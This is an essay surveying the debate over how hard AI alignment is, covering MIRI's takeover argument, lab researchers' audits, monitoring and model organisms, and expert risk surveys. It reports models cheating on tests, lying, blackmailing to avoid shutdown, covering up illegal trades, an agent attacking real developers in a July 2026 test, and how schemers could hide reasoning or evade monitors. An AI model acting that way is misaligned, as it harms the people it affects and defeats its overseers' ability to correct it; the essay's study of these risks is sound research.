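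OpenAI's researchers meant RLHF to be one component of a plan for extending the method to systems that people cannot judge unaided. In debate, a proposal by Irving and others, two AI systems argue and a person decides which made the better case. In iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal, many copies of a system that imitates people work together on a problem too hard for one of them. Yudkowsky objected that iterated amplification hides the hard part of the problem in how the copies interact. Ngo broadly agrees, and adds that the engineering work on RLHF soon went ahead without much connection to these proposals.

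### The strongest case for iteration

Anthropic made the general argument most fully in a 2023 statement. It said that researchers need frequent contact with what they study, because there are too many possible systems, failures and remedies to sort through by thought alone. People who try may spend years on problems that never arise and miss large ones that do. Anthropic thought this work required the most capable models, since some dangers and some safety methods appear only in them. It acknowledged that working with these models risks accelerating the technology it is worried about.

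Anthropic did not assume that alignment would be easy. It described three possibilities:

| Scenario | How hard alignment is | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods such as RLHF are largely enough | Speed up good uses and work on misuse and social disruption |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find the dangers and develop safe ways to train powerful systems |
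| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Collect evidence of this and sound the alarm |

Iteration looks most useful in the intermediate case. The pessimistic case is a problem for it because, as Anthropic conceded, such a world might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, in which case years of encouraging experiments would not distinguish the two. Anthropic's answer was to look for early signs of deception and power-seeking, and to act as though the pessimistic case were still possible. That is sensible, but it relies on the signs appearing early enough. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one LessWrong reader gave the more resigned defence that nobody knows how to make real progress without experiments, so people have to find a way to make them work.

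Barak extended the argument in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, posted on Windows on Theory in 2025. He was working at OpenAI by then but stressed that the views were his own. He expected future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, so he thought lessons from current models were useful and doubted any safety method that showed no sign of working on them.

He compared AI safety to computer security, where protection comes from many imperfect layers and unglamorous preparation, and he did not expect one brilliant idea to solve the problem. Finding a flaw in a program, for instance, does little good unless its maker already has a secure way to send out fixes. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a widely used hash function, in 1996. Practical attacks followed in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

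Barak also puts detection ahead of prevention. If a chatbot's only defence is to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker can keep rephrasing until one attempt succeeds. If the company also watches for suspicious patterns, the attacker has to escape notice on every attempt. A monitor can also raise an alarm on weak evidence without disrupting the service for other users, as long as someone has time to investigate.

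The benefit of layering safeguards depends on their failing independently. If three independent safeguards each miss one attack in a hundred, only one attack in a million gets past all three. But if the same weakness defeats all of them, three safeguards are no better than one. Yudkowsky's character Coral made this point about seven encryption keys stored on the same disk. An AI system that understood its safeguards could look for a shared weakness, and safeguards built from similar models might well have one.

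Barak partly answers this by arguing that the damage a hostile superintelligence could do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world two hundred years ago, but today other countries contain it. Many well-behaved AI systems could similarly contain a hostile one. This weakens the idea of a single fatal mistake, provided that most systems are aligned and don't all fail at once. A flaw in a training method that everybody uses would violate both conditions.

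He is at least as worried as Christiano was. Commercial aviation took about fifty years to cut its death rate roughly a hundredfold, and he does not think AI developers have that long. He also says that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably follow their instructions when an adversary controls some of their input.

Barak's background complicates a simple cultural explanation of the disagreement. He is a theorist who knows the history of broken security systems as well as anyone at MIRI. He concluded from that history that people should build layers of defense, monitor them and keep repairing them, while Yudkowsky concluded that people should distrust any design without a clear argument for its safety. Both lessons are respected in computer security.

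### What a career of repairs teaches

In the experiments from Pong to InstructGPT, a system misbehaved, someone noticed, and a change to the training reduced the problem. Someone who has watched this happen many times will reasonably expect it to happen again. Under the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, a person who has seen 50 out of 50 failures repaired should give a 51/52 chance, about 98%, that the next one can be repaired too.

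The rule assumes that the next failure is drawn from the same barrel as the earlier ones, to use Yudkowsky's comparison. But researchers could repair the earlier failures only because someone noticed them. A researcher's experience contains no fault that stayed hidden throughout testing and did irreparable harm, and it would contain none even if such faults were likely.

MIRI's researchers learned from different cases. They had mostly failed to solve even their simplified problems. Neither group's experience is a fair sample of the problems a superintelligence would present, but the experimenters had the advantage of working on the kind of system companies actually built.

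### Ideas that machine learning had no place for

Ngo (2026) argues in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that experimental habits also limited what researchers could think about. An "ontology" here means the basic concepts a community uses to describe its subject. In traditional machine learning, a system's goal was whatever reward its designers specified, so the idea of simply telling an AI what to do in English hardly made sense in those terms.

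Another example is situational awareness, which roughly means a system's knowledge of itself and its situation, including whether someone is training or testing it. A program that labels photographs has no such knowledge, so the term was unnecessary in the classic vocabulary. People who worried about superintelligence needed it because a system that can recognise a test could behave well during tests and badly otherwise. Ngo believes that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, moved towards alignment research partly because a talk by the researcher Ajeya Cotra persuaded him to take the idea seriously.

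Ngo says machine-learning researchers responded to such concepts with objections that their proponents found trivial. He thinks the researchers were partly honestly confused and partly reluctant, because accepting the ideas would have had large consequences for their careers and identities. Alignment researchers, he says, wasted effort translating their ideas into machine-learning terms and sometimes confused themselves. He thinks the term "goal misgeneralisation" wrongly suggests that there is one correct way to generalise from training. He now places much less value on his own paper explaining alignment in the language of deep learning, and would tell his younger self to pay less attention to that language.

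In *Defining alignment research*, he made a related complaint, comparing machine learning to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists studied what animals did and refused to speculate about their minds. Studying behaviour alone works for a narrow task. But a system that behaves consistently across very different tasks is hard to predict without some idea of what is going on inside it, and two systems with different aims may behave identically while anyone is watching.

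Ngo's history describes a success for the security-rigour camp, whose members were discussing systems that understand their own situation before anyone could build one. A researcher who waited for a benchmark would have started late. But his examples are mostly ideas that turned out well, and he considers many concepts now popular in alignment, including scheming, too vague to support clear thinking. Without an outside test, it is hard to tell at the time whether an unfamiliar idea is ahead of the evidence or only confused.

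Experiments supplied such a test in a case Ngo is less sure about. Owain Evans, an alignment researcher, studied "out-of-context reasoning", in which a model acts on information from its training that isn't in the prompt. For example, a model might read during training that a certain chatbot always answers in German, and later answer in German when told it is that chatbot. A system would need this kind of ability to use what it had read about its own testing. Ngo concedes that putting the idea in machine-learning terms seems to have helped Evans and others do interesting experiments on it. He also credits machine-learning researchers with making alignment researchers more precise.

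The same argument started again in the comments on Ngo's essay. Ngo had praised a group of writers outside the main safety organisations who explain language models in terms of personas, or characters that a model takes on. Leo Gao was not convinced that this work had produced anything of value, and said it looked to him like a set of stories that no evidence could refute.

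## What recent models have shown and how each camp reads it

By 2025 alignment researchers had much more to argue about than Pong and InstructGPT. Companies were using large amounts of reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents, and many researchers had expected this kind of training to produce deceptive, power-seeking systems. The results have changed several prominent people's minds, but the two camps remain far apart. They mainly disagree about whether researchers can learn enough from the failures visible in today's models before the first critical try.

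### The argument that there is only one try

As Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Yudkowsky announced on April Fool's Day 2022 that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Three years later he and Soares made their full case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* gives much the same argument more briefly, in roughly five steps:

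1. AI will not stop at human ability. Computers are faster than brains and easier to expand. In Go, AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest in about a year.
2. An AI that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep working towards a result whatever gets in its way. People who try to switch it off or change its goal are in its way.
3. Training rewards behaviour, and developers cannot choose the goals that produce the behaviour. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, and later invented junk food.
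4. More resources and fewer rivals help with almost any goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore take what people need to live, even if it had nothing against them.
5. Developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to take over. If it has the wrong goals, it has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough, and by then nobody can correct the mistake.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. But Yudkowsky does not think alignment is impossible. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he said he was not claiming that people would fail if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

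*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the period when an AI cannot kill everyone "Before" and the period when it can "After". Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator in their online notes to the book, which readers quoted at length in the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. To learn whether a colleague called Bob would abuse absolute power, someone could first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still remove him, so his good behaviour would reveal little.

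This argument does not require AI to improve suddenly, because even with gradual progress, one system will be the first that could take over. But a method that works in one situation will not necessarily fail in a different one. One reader pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The pessimists reply that the chance to take over, unlike a move to Australia, changes what an AI has reason to do. That is a good reply if the AI already has bad goals. If training has given it good ones, the opportunity should not tempt it, so the fifth step holds only if the third does.

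### The argument that there will be many

Barak, who wrote the original "non-review", thought the story of Bob left out most of what would happen. He expected companies to build many generations of Bobs and give each more responsibility than the last. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and another might run a real town. For the pessimists to be right, every Bob would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak found very unlikely. He expected a badly aligned series of models to cause harm on a growing scale well before any of them could kill everyone. He said people might still ignore the warnings, but they would then have failed despite having many chances to get it right.

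Another reader explained how smooth progress could still produce a sudden change in behaviour. If an AI's estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only when the estimate reaches 23%, nobody sees anything wrong for 22 days. Barak answered that many copies of the AI would be running, at several companies, and some would probably try too early and get caught. A third reader imagined that all sufficiently clever schemers might wait for one another. Researchers could then study only the clumsier schemers, which might differ from the dangerous ones in the ways that matter.

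The optimists also have an answer to the third step. In 2019, when Bengio, Russell and LeCun debated whether AI could ever understand human values, the leading systems learned by trial and error in simulations. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing against itself, and nothing in that training required it to learn about people. Language models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing. Safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, says this gives them a fairly innate understanding of human values. MIRI replies that an AI can pass an ethics test without caring about ethics.

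The time available matters too. In a discussion of *The Problem*, one critic thought an AI takeover would be about three times less likely if people had three years to work with AI of nearly human ability before it was clearly superintelligent. That is only one person's judgement, but it suggests that gradual progress could change the odds a great deal without removing the first critical try.

### Leike's falling scores

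The first agents trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, recalls that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied frequently, and most models of that period would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In early 2025 Leike, who by then led alignment research at Anthropic, was worried enough to write an internal memo about this behavior, which he now says did not age well.

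Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits. Researchers give one AI a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and have it try to make the model under test misbehave. Another AI reads the transcript and scores it. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

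The fixes were also simple. To stop blackmail and similar behaviour by agents, Anthropic added some examples of good conduct, some new reinforcement-learning tasks, and synthetic data for the reward model. The rate of such behaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote.

An experimentally minded reader will see a repeat of what happened with RLHF. A new kind of training caused a new kind of failure, researchers measured it, and they mostly fixed it within months, as the empirical-iteration camp had predicted.

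Some pessimists had predicted the same numbers. In the 2025 discussion, one of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming wrote that observed misbehaviour would fall to zero by default and would seem like progress. Models would get better at recognising tests, and companies would train away whatever bad behaviour they saw without fixing its cause. A security-minded reader might also notice Leike's footnote that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. If a little training can make a model behave well or badly, its good behaviour may be superficial.

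Anthropic has some evidence against the idea that its models behave well only because they recognise tests. Its researchers found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect a test, and removed it. If suspicion had been keeping misbehaviour scores low, they should have risen. Instead, the final model was both less suspicious and better behaved. This is more useful than another low score because test recognition and real good behaviour would have led to different results. But it wasn't a controlled experiment, since Anthropic was also improving the model in other ways. Leike also says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

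Leike does not think the hard part is over. He said researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people could read a model's output and tell whether it was good. Once people could no longer do this, he wrote, researchers would be trying to improve a score on a test they could neither inspect nor fully trust. Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on ways to supervise tasks with no clear right answer, and had made little progress.

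Leike hopes people will not have to align a superintelligence themselves. Instead, they would need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. He thinks they can check its work because it is in their own field. One reader objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes, and their small judgements would affect every stage of the research. Leike suggests having models repeat important results many times, which helps with random errors but much less with errors that all the copies share.

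### Hubinger's reading of the same models

Evan Hubinger runs the team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment methods. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. If he had to choose, he would probably pick what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical person would. He is still very worried, because he thinks the conditions that were supposed to make alignment hard have not yet arisen.

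In early 2024 he had described three ways in which training might produce a model with bad goals, and in November 2025 he went back to them:

| How the model goes wrong | Chance of catastrophe he gave in 2024 | What he thought in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough to create bad goals | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a bad character the model learned from text | 10–15% | This has happened, but so far only in forms that are easy to detect |
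| Training on long tasks in the real world creates an agent that seeks power | 20–25% | Companies have hardly begun such training |

The good news therefore mostly concerns the danger he had always thought least likely.

He expects the second danger to get worse. Today's badly behaved models often seem to be imitating AIs from fiction, which is why they do theatrical things like blackmail and write their plans where people can read them. A more capable model could instead act as it predicts a real misaligned superintelligence would, by hiding its aims.

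The third danger is closest to MIRI's argument. Companies would pay a lot for an AI that could run a business for years. Training for that job rewards a system for gaining money and influence and for staying in operation, and enough of this training may produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. The agent would want to keep those goals, so it would behave as its trainers wished. Because training adjusts only what affects the score, there would then be no pressure to correct those goals.

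Hubinger agrees with the pessimists about the problem and with the experimenters about what to do next. He wants researchers to practise on small, deliberately misaligned models, called model organisms. Because the researchers put the fault in each model themselves, they can tell whether a method finds or fixes it. He also wants tools for reading a network's internal workings, because a smarter model may get better at behaving well in a test without getting better at keeping the test out of its thoughts. He thinks having an AI do the research is a very good plan, but that people still have to work on the hard problems now, partly because they may need to solve some of them before they can trust the AI.

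His argument about long tasks is the strongest reason to doubt that the 2025 results will last. He names a kind of training and gives a reason to expect it to be different, and researchers can test a small version first.

### Two researchers who became optimists

Garriga-Alonso drew the opposite conclusion. He told Transformer that he quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He remained partly involved in the field. A training programme for safety researchers listed him as a mentor, and he told applicants that alignment was basically solved for current models but that future ones still posed some risk.

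The month before he quit, Garriga-Alonso (2025) argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that more reinforcement learning had mostly made models better at doing what their developers wanted. One of his examples was an Apollo Research experiment in which a model trades shares for a company. Under pressure from its managers, the model makes an illegal trade using inside information from a colleague, then covers it up. Garriga-Alonso thought the model had guessed that its managers wanted this. The model almost never behaved this way when the instructions clearly forbade it, and nearly always did when they encouraged it.

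An experiment by Cundy and Gleave also impressed him. They trained a simple detector to recognise lies from a model's internal activity, then rewarded the model for not setting it off. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. In this case the model did not learn to fool the detector, although a security-minded researcher would have expected it to. His evidence on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules, was weaker. Larger models were not consistently harder to trick, and he called the result basically a wash.

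The obvious objection is that these models were too weak to take over, so they had no reason to try. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, an essay sympathetic to the optimists, concedes that people trust current models mostly because of this weakness. Garriga-Alonso answered that the models were also too weak to hide a plot in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and nobody had seen them planning to take over the world. This is a good answer as long as models keep reasoning where people can read it. His opponent in the recorded debate *Will we get alignment by default?* replied that current methods are too weak to scale and that people may get only one chance.

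David Dalrymple's change was larger. His earlier plan relied on mathematical proofs and was among the most demanding anyone has proposed. According to Transformer, in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad" online, explained why in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a conversation with an interviewer who uses the name Vals. Around 2012 he doubted that AI was dangerous, because he thought advanced minds would tend towards similar values. AlphaGo changed his mind in 2016 by showing that a machine could be a brilliant strategist without any wisdom. He accepts that only a tiny fraction of possible minds have good values, and that picking one out would take a huge amount of information. But language models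 changed his mind back, because he thinks human writing contains that information, so a model trained on it starts close enough to good values that further improvement will probably bring it closer. He still regards a system like AlphaZero, trained from nothing to pursue a goal, as a warning, and he calls a 5–8% risk unacceptable.

In *Dialogue*, a debate from the same month, Gabriel Alfour said that models regularly lied to him for no good reason. Dalrymple agreed that they often try to deceive users. He compared them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. He also said that existing tests measure the quality he had in mind very poorly, and that he had regained his confidence largely by talking to the models.

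Vendrov, in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, saw only two possibilities, that the models had fooled someone who understood the risks better than almost anyone, or that technical alignment was basically solved. A reader suggested a more ordinary explanation, that people tend to grow fond of anything they spend thousands of hours with. Dalrymple could still be right. But by Bayes's rule, going from 45% to 6.5% requires evidence about twelve times as likely in worlds where people survive as in worlds where they don't. Pleasant conversations cannot be that informative if a misaligned model would be equally pleasant. Dalrymple's argument about human writing is better evidence, and others can examine it without talking to a model for a thousand hours.

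Neither camp predicted how much language models would learn from text. MIRI's diamond computer had to start without human concepts, and machine-learning researchers thought they would have to teach values through rewards. The models' success at learning from text is the largest surprise in the optimists' favour. It is more direct evidence about whether a model understands what people want than about what long training as an agent will do to it.

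### Barak's mixed report

Barak never became as confident as Garriga-Alonso. In March, Barak (2026) wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not quickly enough to match the growing stakes. They could still be dishonest, exploit flaws in their rewards and fail under deliberate attacks. He did not think AI could take over alignment research and complete it, because he thought the work needed many rounds of experiments and companies would keep putting models to more dangerous uses in the meantime. He thought governments were doing even worse, but considered a pause impractical.

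Barak thought the best news was that alignment had kept improving after models became too capable and too widely used for people to supervise everything they did. Researchers did this by using models to monitor other models, which works only if the monitors do not secretly help the models they are watching. He had seen no very significant scheming or collusion.

Security-minded readers will object that successful schemers would leave the same record. Barak recognises this problem and warned that if models did start to scheme, researchers would find it hard even to measure how well aligned they were. He is counting on people to notice the early, incompetent stages of scheming first, and so far the worst behaviour anyone has found has been easy to see.

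### The July attacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provided a serious example in July 2026 from a test of whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI had switched on internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*, AISI attributed 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

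In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, but the developer rejected it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no real-world harm and said the conditions were unlike the model's commercial use. AISI then searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour and began building a way to monitor tests as they run.

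One innocent explanation is that the model thought everything was part of the exercise. Anthropic had found four other incidents in which evaluators told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it. Anthropic's account of those incidents does not cover the AISI test, so it cannot show whether Mythos 5 made a similar mistake.

The security-rigour camp had long predicted that a system searching hard for success would find methods its designers never meant to allow. The attacks fit that prediction whether or not the model knew its targets were real. If the model did know, the attacks also count against Garriga-Alonso's claim that models behave once they know what people want. On the other hand, Mythos 5 attacked without waiting for a moment when it could win, a developer stopped the attack, and AISI could study the transcript afterwards. Barak had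 predicted failures like this, serious enough to alarm people but small enough to learn from.

An experimenter would treat the attacks as one more fault to measure and repair. If later models stopped attacking in similar tests, a pessimist would ask whether they had only learned to recognise the test. To find out, someone would have to repeat Anthropic's work on Opus 4.5: make the later models less likely to recognise a test, then check whether the attacks return.

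### Relying on reasoning that people can read

Many of the reassuring results depend on the chain of thought. Garriga-Alonso relied on it to argue that no models were plotting, and Hubinger said the bad characters found so far were easy to detect partly because they wrote down their reasoning. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how people oversee AI systems now and how their ability to do so might weaken.

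Pessimists do not expect models' reasoning to stay readable. MIRI warns that developers who reject models with dangerous thoughts may end up with models that hide those thoughts. A reader in the 2025 discussion predicted that monitoring the chain of thought would fail once AI systems were powerful enough to kill everyone and run their own economy. The reader's reasons included that the reasoning becomes harder to follow as models learn less from human text. Barak's general answer to such worries was that researchers would be able to observe any worsening as models grew.

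Losing readable reasoning would be more serious for the empirical-iteration camp than another case of blackmail or cheating. Researchers can work on fixing misbehavior they observe, but they learn less from every later test if they can't read the model's reasoning. Leike's "easy mode" lasts only as long as people can understand what models are doing.

### Why the evidence has not settled the argument

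Two people can see the same results, reason correctly and still end up far apart. Suppose each starts out 50% sure that alignment is easy, and then a model behaves well in every test. The first thinks this had a 95% chance of happening if alignment is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard, because a weak model has little to gain from rebelling and a clever one would pretend. By Bayes's rule, her confidence rises to only 51%. The second agrees about the easy case, but thinks a hard problem would probably have shown itself by now, so he gives good behaviour only a 30% chance in that case. His confidence rises to 76%. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is not.)

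The two camps disagree about whether test results from current models carry over to the systems that matter. In terms of Yudkowsky's barrel analogy, the experimenters think current models and those systems come from roughly the same barrel, or at least from a row of barrels that change gradually. The security-minded think the first AI able to take over comes from a different barrel. Better scores cannot settle this, because they all come from current models. The dispute is therefore separate from the one over the logistic success curve.

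The record of 2025 fits the prediction that models will misbehave when they are weak and then look better as companies train them. But it also fits the optimists' prediction, so it is no reason to become more pessimistic. Anyone who counts both the blackmail and its disappearance as support for MIRI is counting the same ambiguous evidence twice.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing alignment with older problems. It uses a scale by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that runs from trivial through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous question in computer science, to impossible. Making steam engines safe took perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and Apollo and the rocketry behind it took more than three million. Alignment has received between 3,600 and 27,000, and the essay tentatively puts it at 10–20% finished. Chatbots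 produced many of these estimates and often disagreed, so the numbers deserve little weight. More usefully, the essay explains that placing alignment near P versus NP requires believing that most current work will not help with superintelligence and that success depends on an abstract discovery that few people, if any, are looking for. Few of the tests described here provide evidence about the second belief.

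### What would change their minds

Barak asked the pessimists what evidence from current AI would shift their views. One reader wanted models to have failure rates close to zero on safety tests within their abilities, which would mean almost never lying in their reasoning, deleting a user's code or refusing a reasonable request. The reader would also accept a full explanation of how GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by today's standards, works. Either would change this reader's expectations, though probably not the overall verdict. Another pessimist objected to the first condition, arguing that researchers who try to drive a failure rate to zero will mistake a lower rate for progress.

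Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if he expected AI systems to be caught several times after seizing a company's data centre, or persuading its leaders to trust them, before any system could succeed. People would then have real practice with AI at that level. He doubted this would happen because he expected progress to be continuous but very fast.

The optimists' views are also conditional. Barak said research might show that scheming gets worse as models grow and that nobody has a good solution. His March assessment depends on continuing to find no significant scheming. It would be much weaker if a model that had behaved well for months turned out to have been hiding a plan, or if a large failure came suddenly, without smaller ones before it. For Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple, the relevant test is whether models that learned values from human writing keep them after long training to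 make money or win influence.

Hubinger's model organisms offer the best chance of producing evidence that both camps would agree beforehand to accept. One team could train models on long business tasks, give some of them hidden goals, and ask a second team to identify those models without access to the training records. The teams could repeat this with increasingly capable models. If the second team's success rate held steady or rose, the security-minded camp would have some reason to think that lessons from one generation of models carry over to the next. If it fell, the experimenters would know roughly how long they could keep trusting their own tests.

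## Whether views on difficulty follow employer and training

If the two camps' backgrounds lead them to read the same results differently, their members' estimates of the danger should vary with employer and training. Researchers have collected such estimates for more than a decade. The largest gap between organisations appears in a small survey that Rob Bensinger ran in May 2021, when he worked at MIRI.

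### Five people from MIRI

As Bensinger reported in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021), he sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres passed the questions on to their colleagues. One question was how likely it is that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The answers differed a great deal by employer:

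| Declared affiliation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | about 21% | 26% |
| Everyone who declared an affiliation other than MIRI | about 28% | 26% |
| None declared | about 45% | 35% |

Only five people said they worked at MIRI, so one person answering 30% instead of 90% would have lowered the mean by 12 points. Another 17 people named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too. Bensinger also warned that people who knew his pessimistic views might have adjusted their answers towards them. But MIRI's leaders have since publicly put the chance of extinction above 90%, so the gap is probably real even if 80% is a poor estimate of what MIRI's staff thought.

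In 2017, Bensinger guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. In his later survey, 58% of the researchers from those organisations did. He thought opinion had partly shifted since then, but admitted that his original guess might have been wrong.

Another survey from the same period gave much lower probabilities. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers about AI and existential catastrophe in August 2020, and 75 answered. The mean was 23% and the median 10%. Of the 43 people who named an employer, one worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey.

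MIRI staff account for only part of the difference. Without the five declared MIRI staff, Bensinger's overall mean falls from 40% to about 35%, still well above 23%.

The two surveys also asked different things. Clarke and his colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, including deliberate misuse. Bensinger's question covered only AI that does not do what its deployers intended. Clarke's survey produced the lower number even though its question was broader, perhaps partly because "existential catastrophe" sounds worse than Bensinger's wording, a future "drastically" less good than it might have been. Clarke and his colleagues also had people choose from a list that began with the smallest probabilities and offered fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, whereas Bensinger let people write any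 number. Clarke and his colleagues did not approach OpenAI or DeepMind.

Wording can change even one person's answer a lot. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% but added that it would be more like 15% on a narrower reading of the question. That 35-point difference is larger than the gap between the two surveys.

Neither survey measured how hard people think alignment is. Clarke and his colleagues asked researchers to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to estimate how likely each cause was. The median researcher gave only 50% to the three scenarios about misaligned AI. The rest went to war, misuse and other causes. Two people who agree about alignment can therefore give very different estimates of the total risk.

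### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a useful comparison because it mostly surveyed researchers outside AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, the conference where Rahimi gave his talk about alchemy, and received 111 answers. About two-thirds came from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in one fellowship in Cambridge.

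People rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5. Their answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off. The other expected advanced AI to behave like an agent, with drives of its own. The average ratings for some of the statements were:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
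| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at research than the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers' average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated these statements. Their views on switching AI off are very different from those of the other two groups, but all three groups have similar views on self-preservation.

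These clusters do not match the two alignment camps. Yudkowsky and Hubinger both expect advanced AI to act as an agent, but they disagree about what to do next. Field's results are therefore better evidence about the gap between alignment researchers and the rest of machine learning than about the one between MIRI and the labs.

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas, including "instrumental convergence", the technical name for MIRI's point that resources and survival help with almost any goal. About 63% had never heard of the idea or knew only its name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain scepticism better than disagreement does. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people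 who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

Field ran one direct test of influence. He gave each person one of four short passages at random. Three were about the dangers of technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but by too little to rule out chance, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey. Reading for a few minutes is also a poor test of how several years among like-minded colleagues might affect someone's views.

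Older evidence suggests that academic background matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* mentions a survey from 2012 to 2014 in which people in the philosophy of AI and similar fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at about 7%. Response bias may have affected both figures, because people who think the subject is silly may not have responded.

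Profession seems to matter less when the question is how fast AI will improve. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts who have made regular forecasts since 2025. For each question about AI progress, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagreed widely, but their professions explained little of the disagreement. If alignment researchers do divide by background, they probably disagree more about what happens once AI becomes very capable than about when it will become so.

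### Who answers and who is missing

Interviews give more detail about people's reasons, but they depend even more on who takes part. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the non-profit FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments like those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The interviewer approached several people at MIRI, but nobody from the organization took part, so MIRI's critics had little opposition.

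Hubinger, one of the 17, gave the best defence of MIRI's methods. He said theory had been the best option when there were no highly capable general models to experiment on. By the time of his interview, he thought the best work was "all empirical". His preference changed because the available models had changed, so a difference in method doesn't always come from a difference in culture.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leading people in AI safety asked participants for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. In memos for the event, some participants argued that alignment might be solvable and that the worst signs had largely gone away, while others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would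 be disastrous in more capable models.

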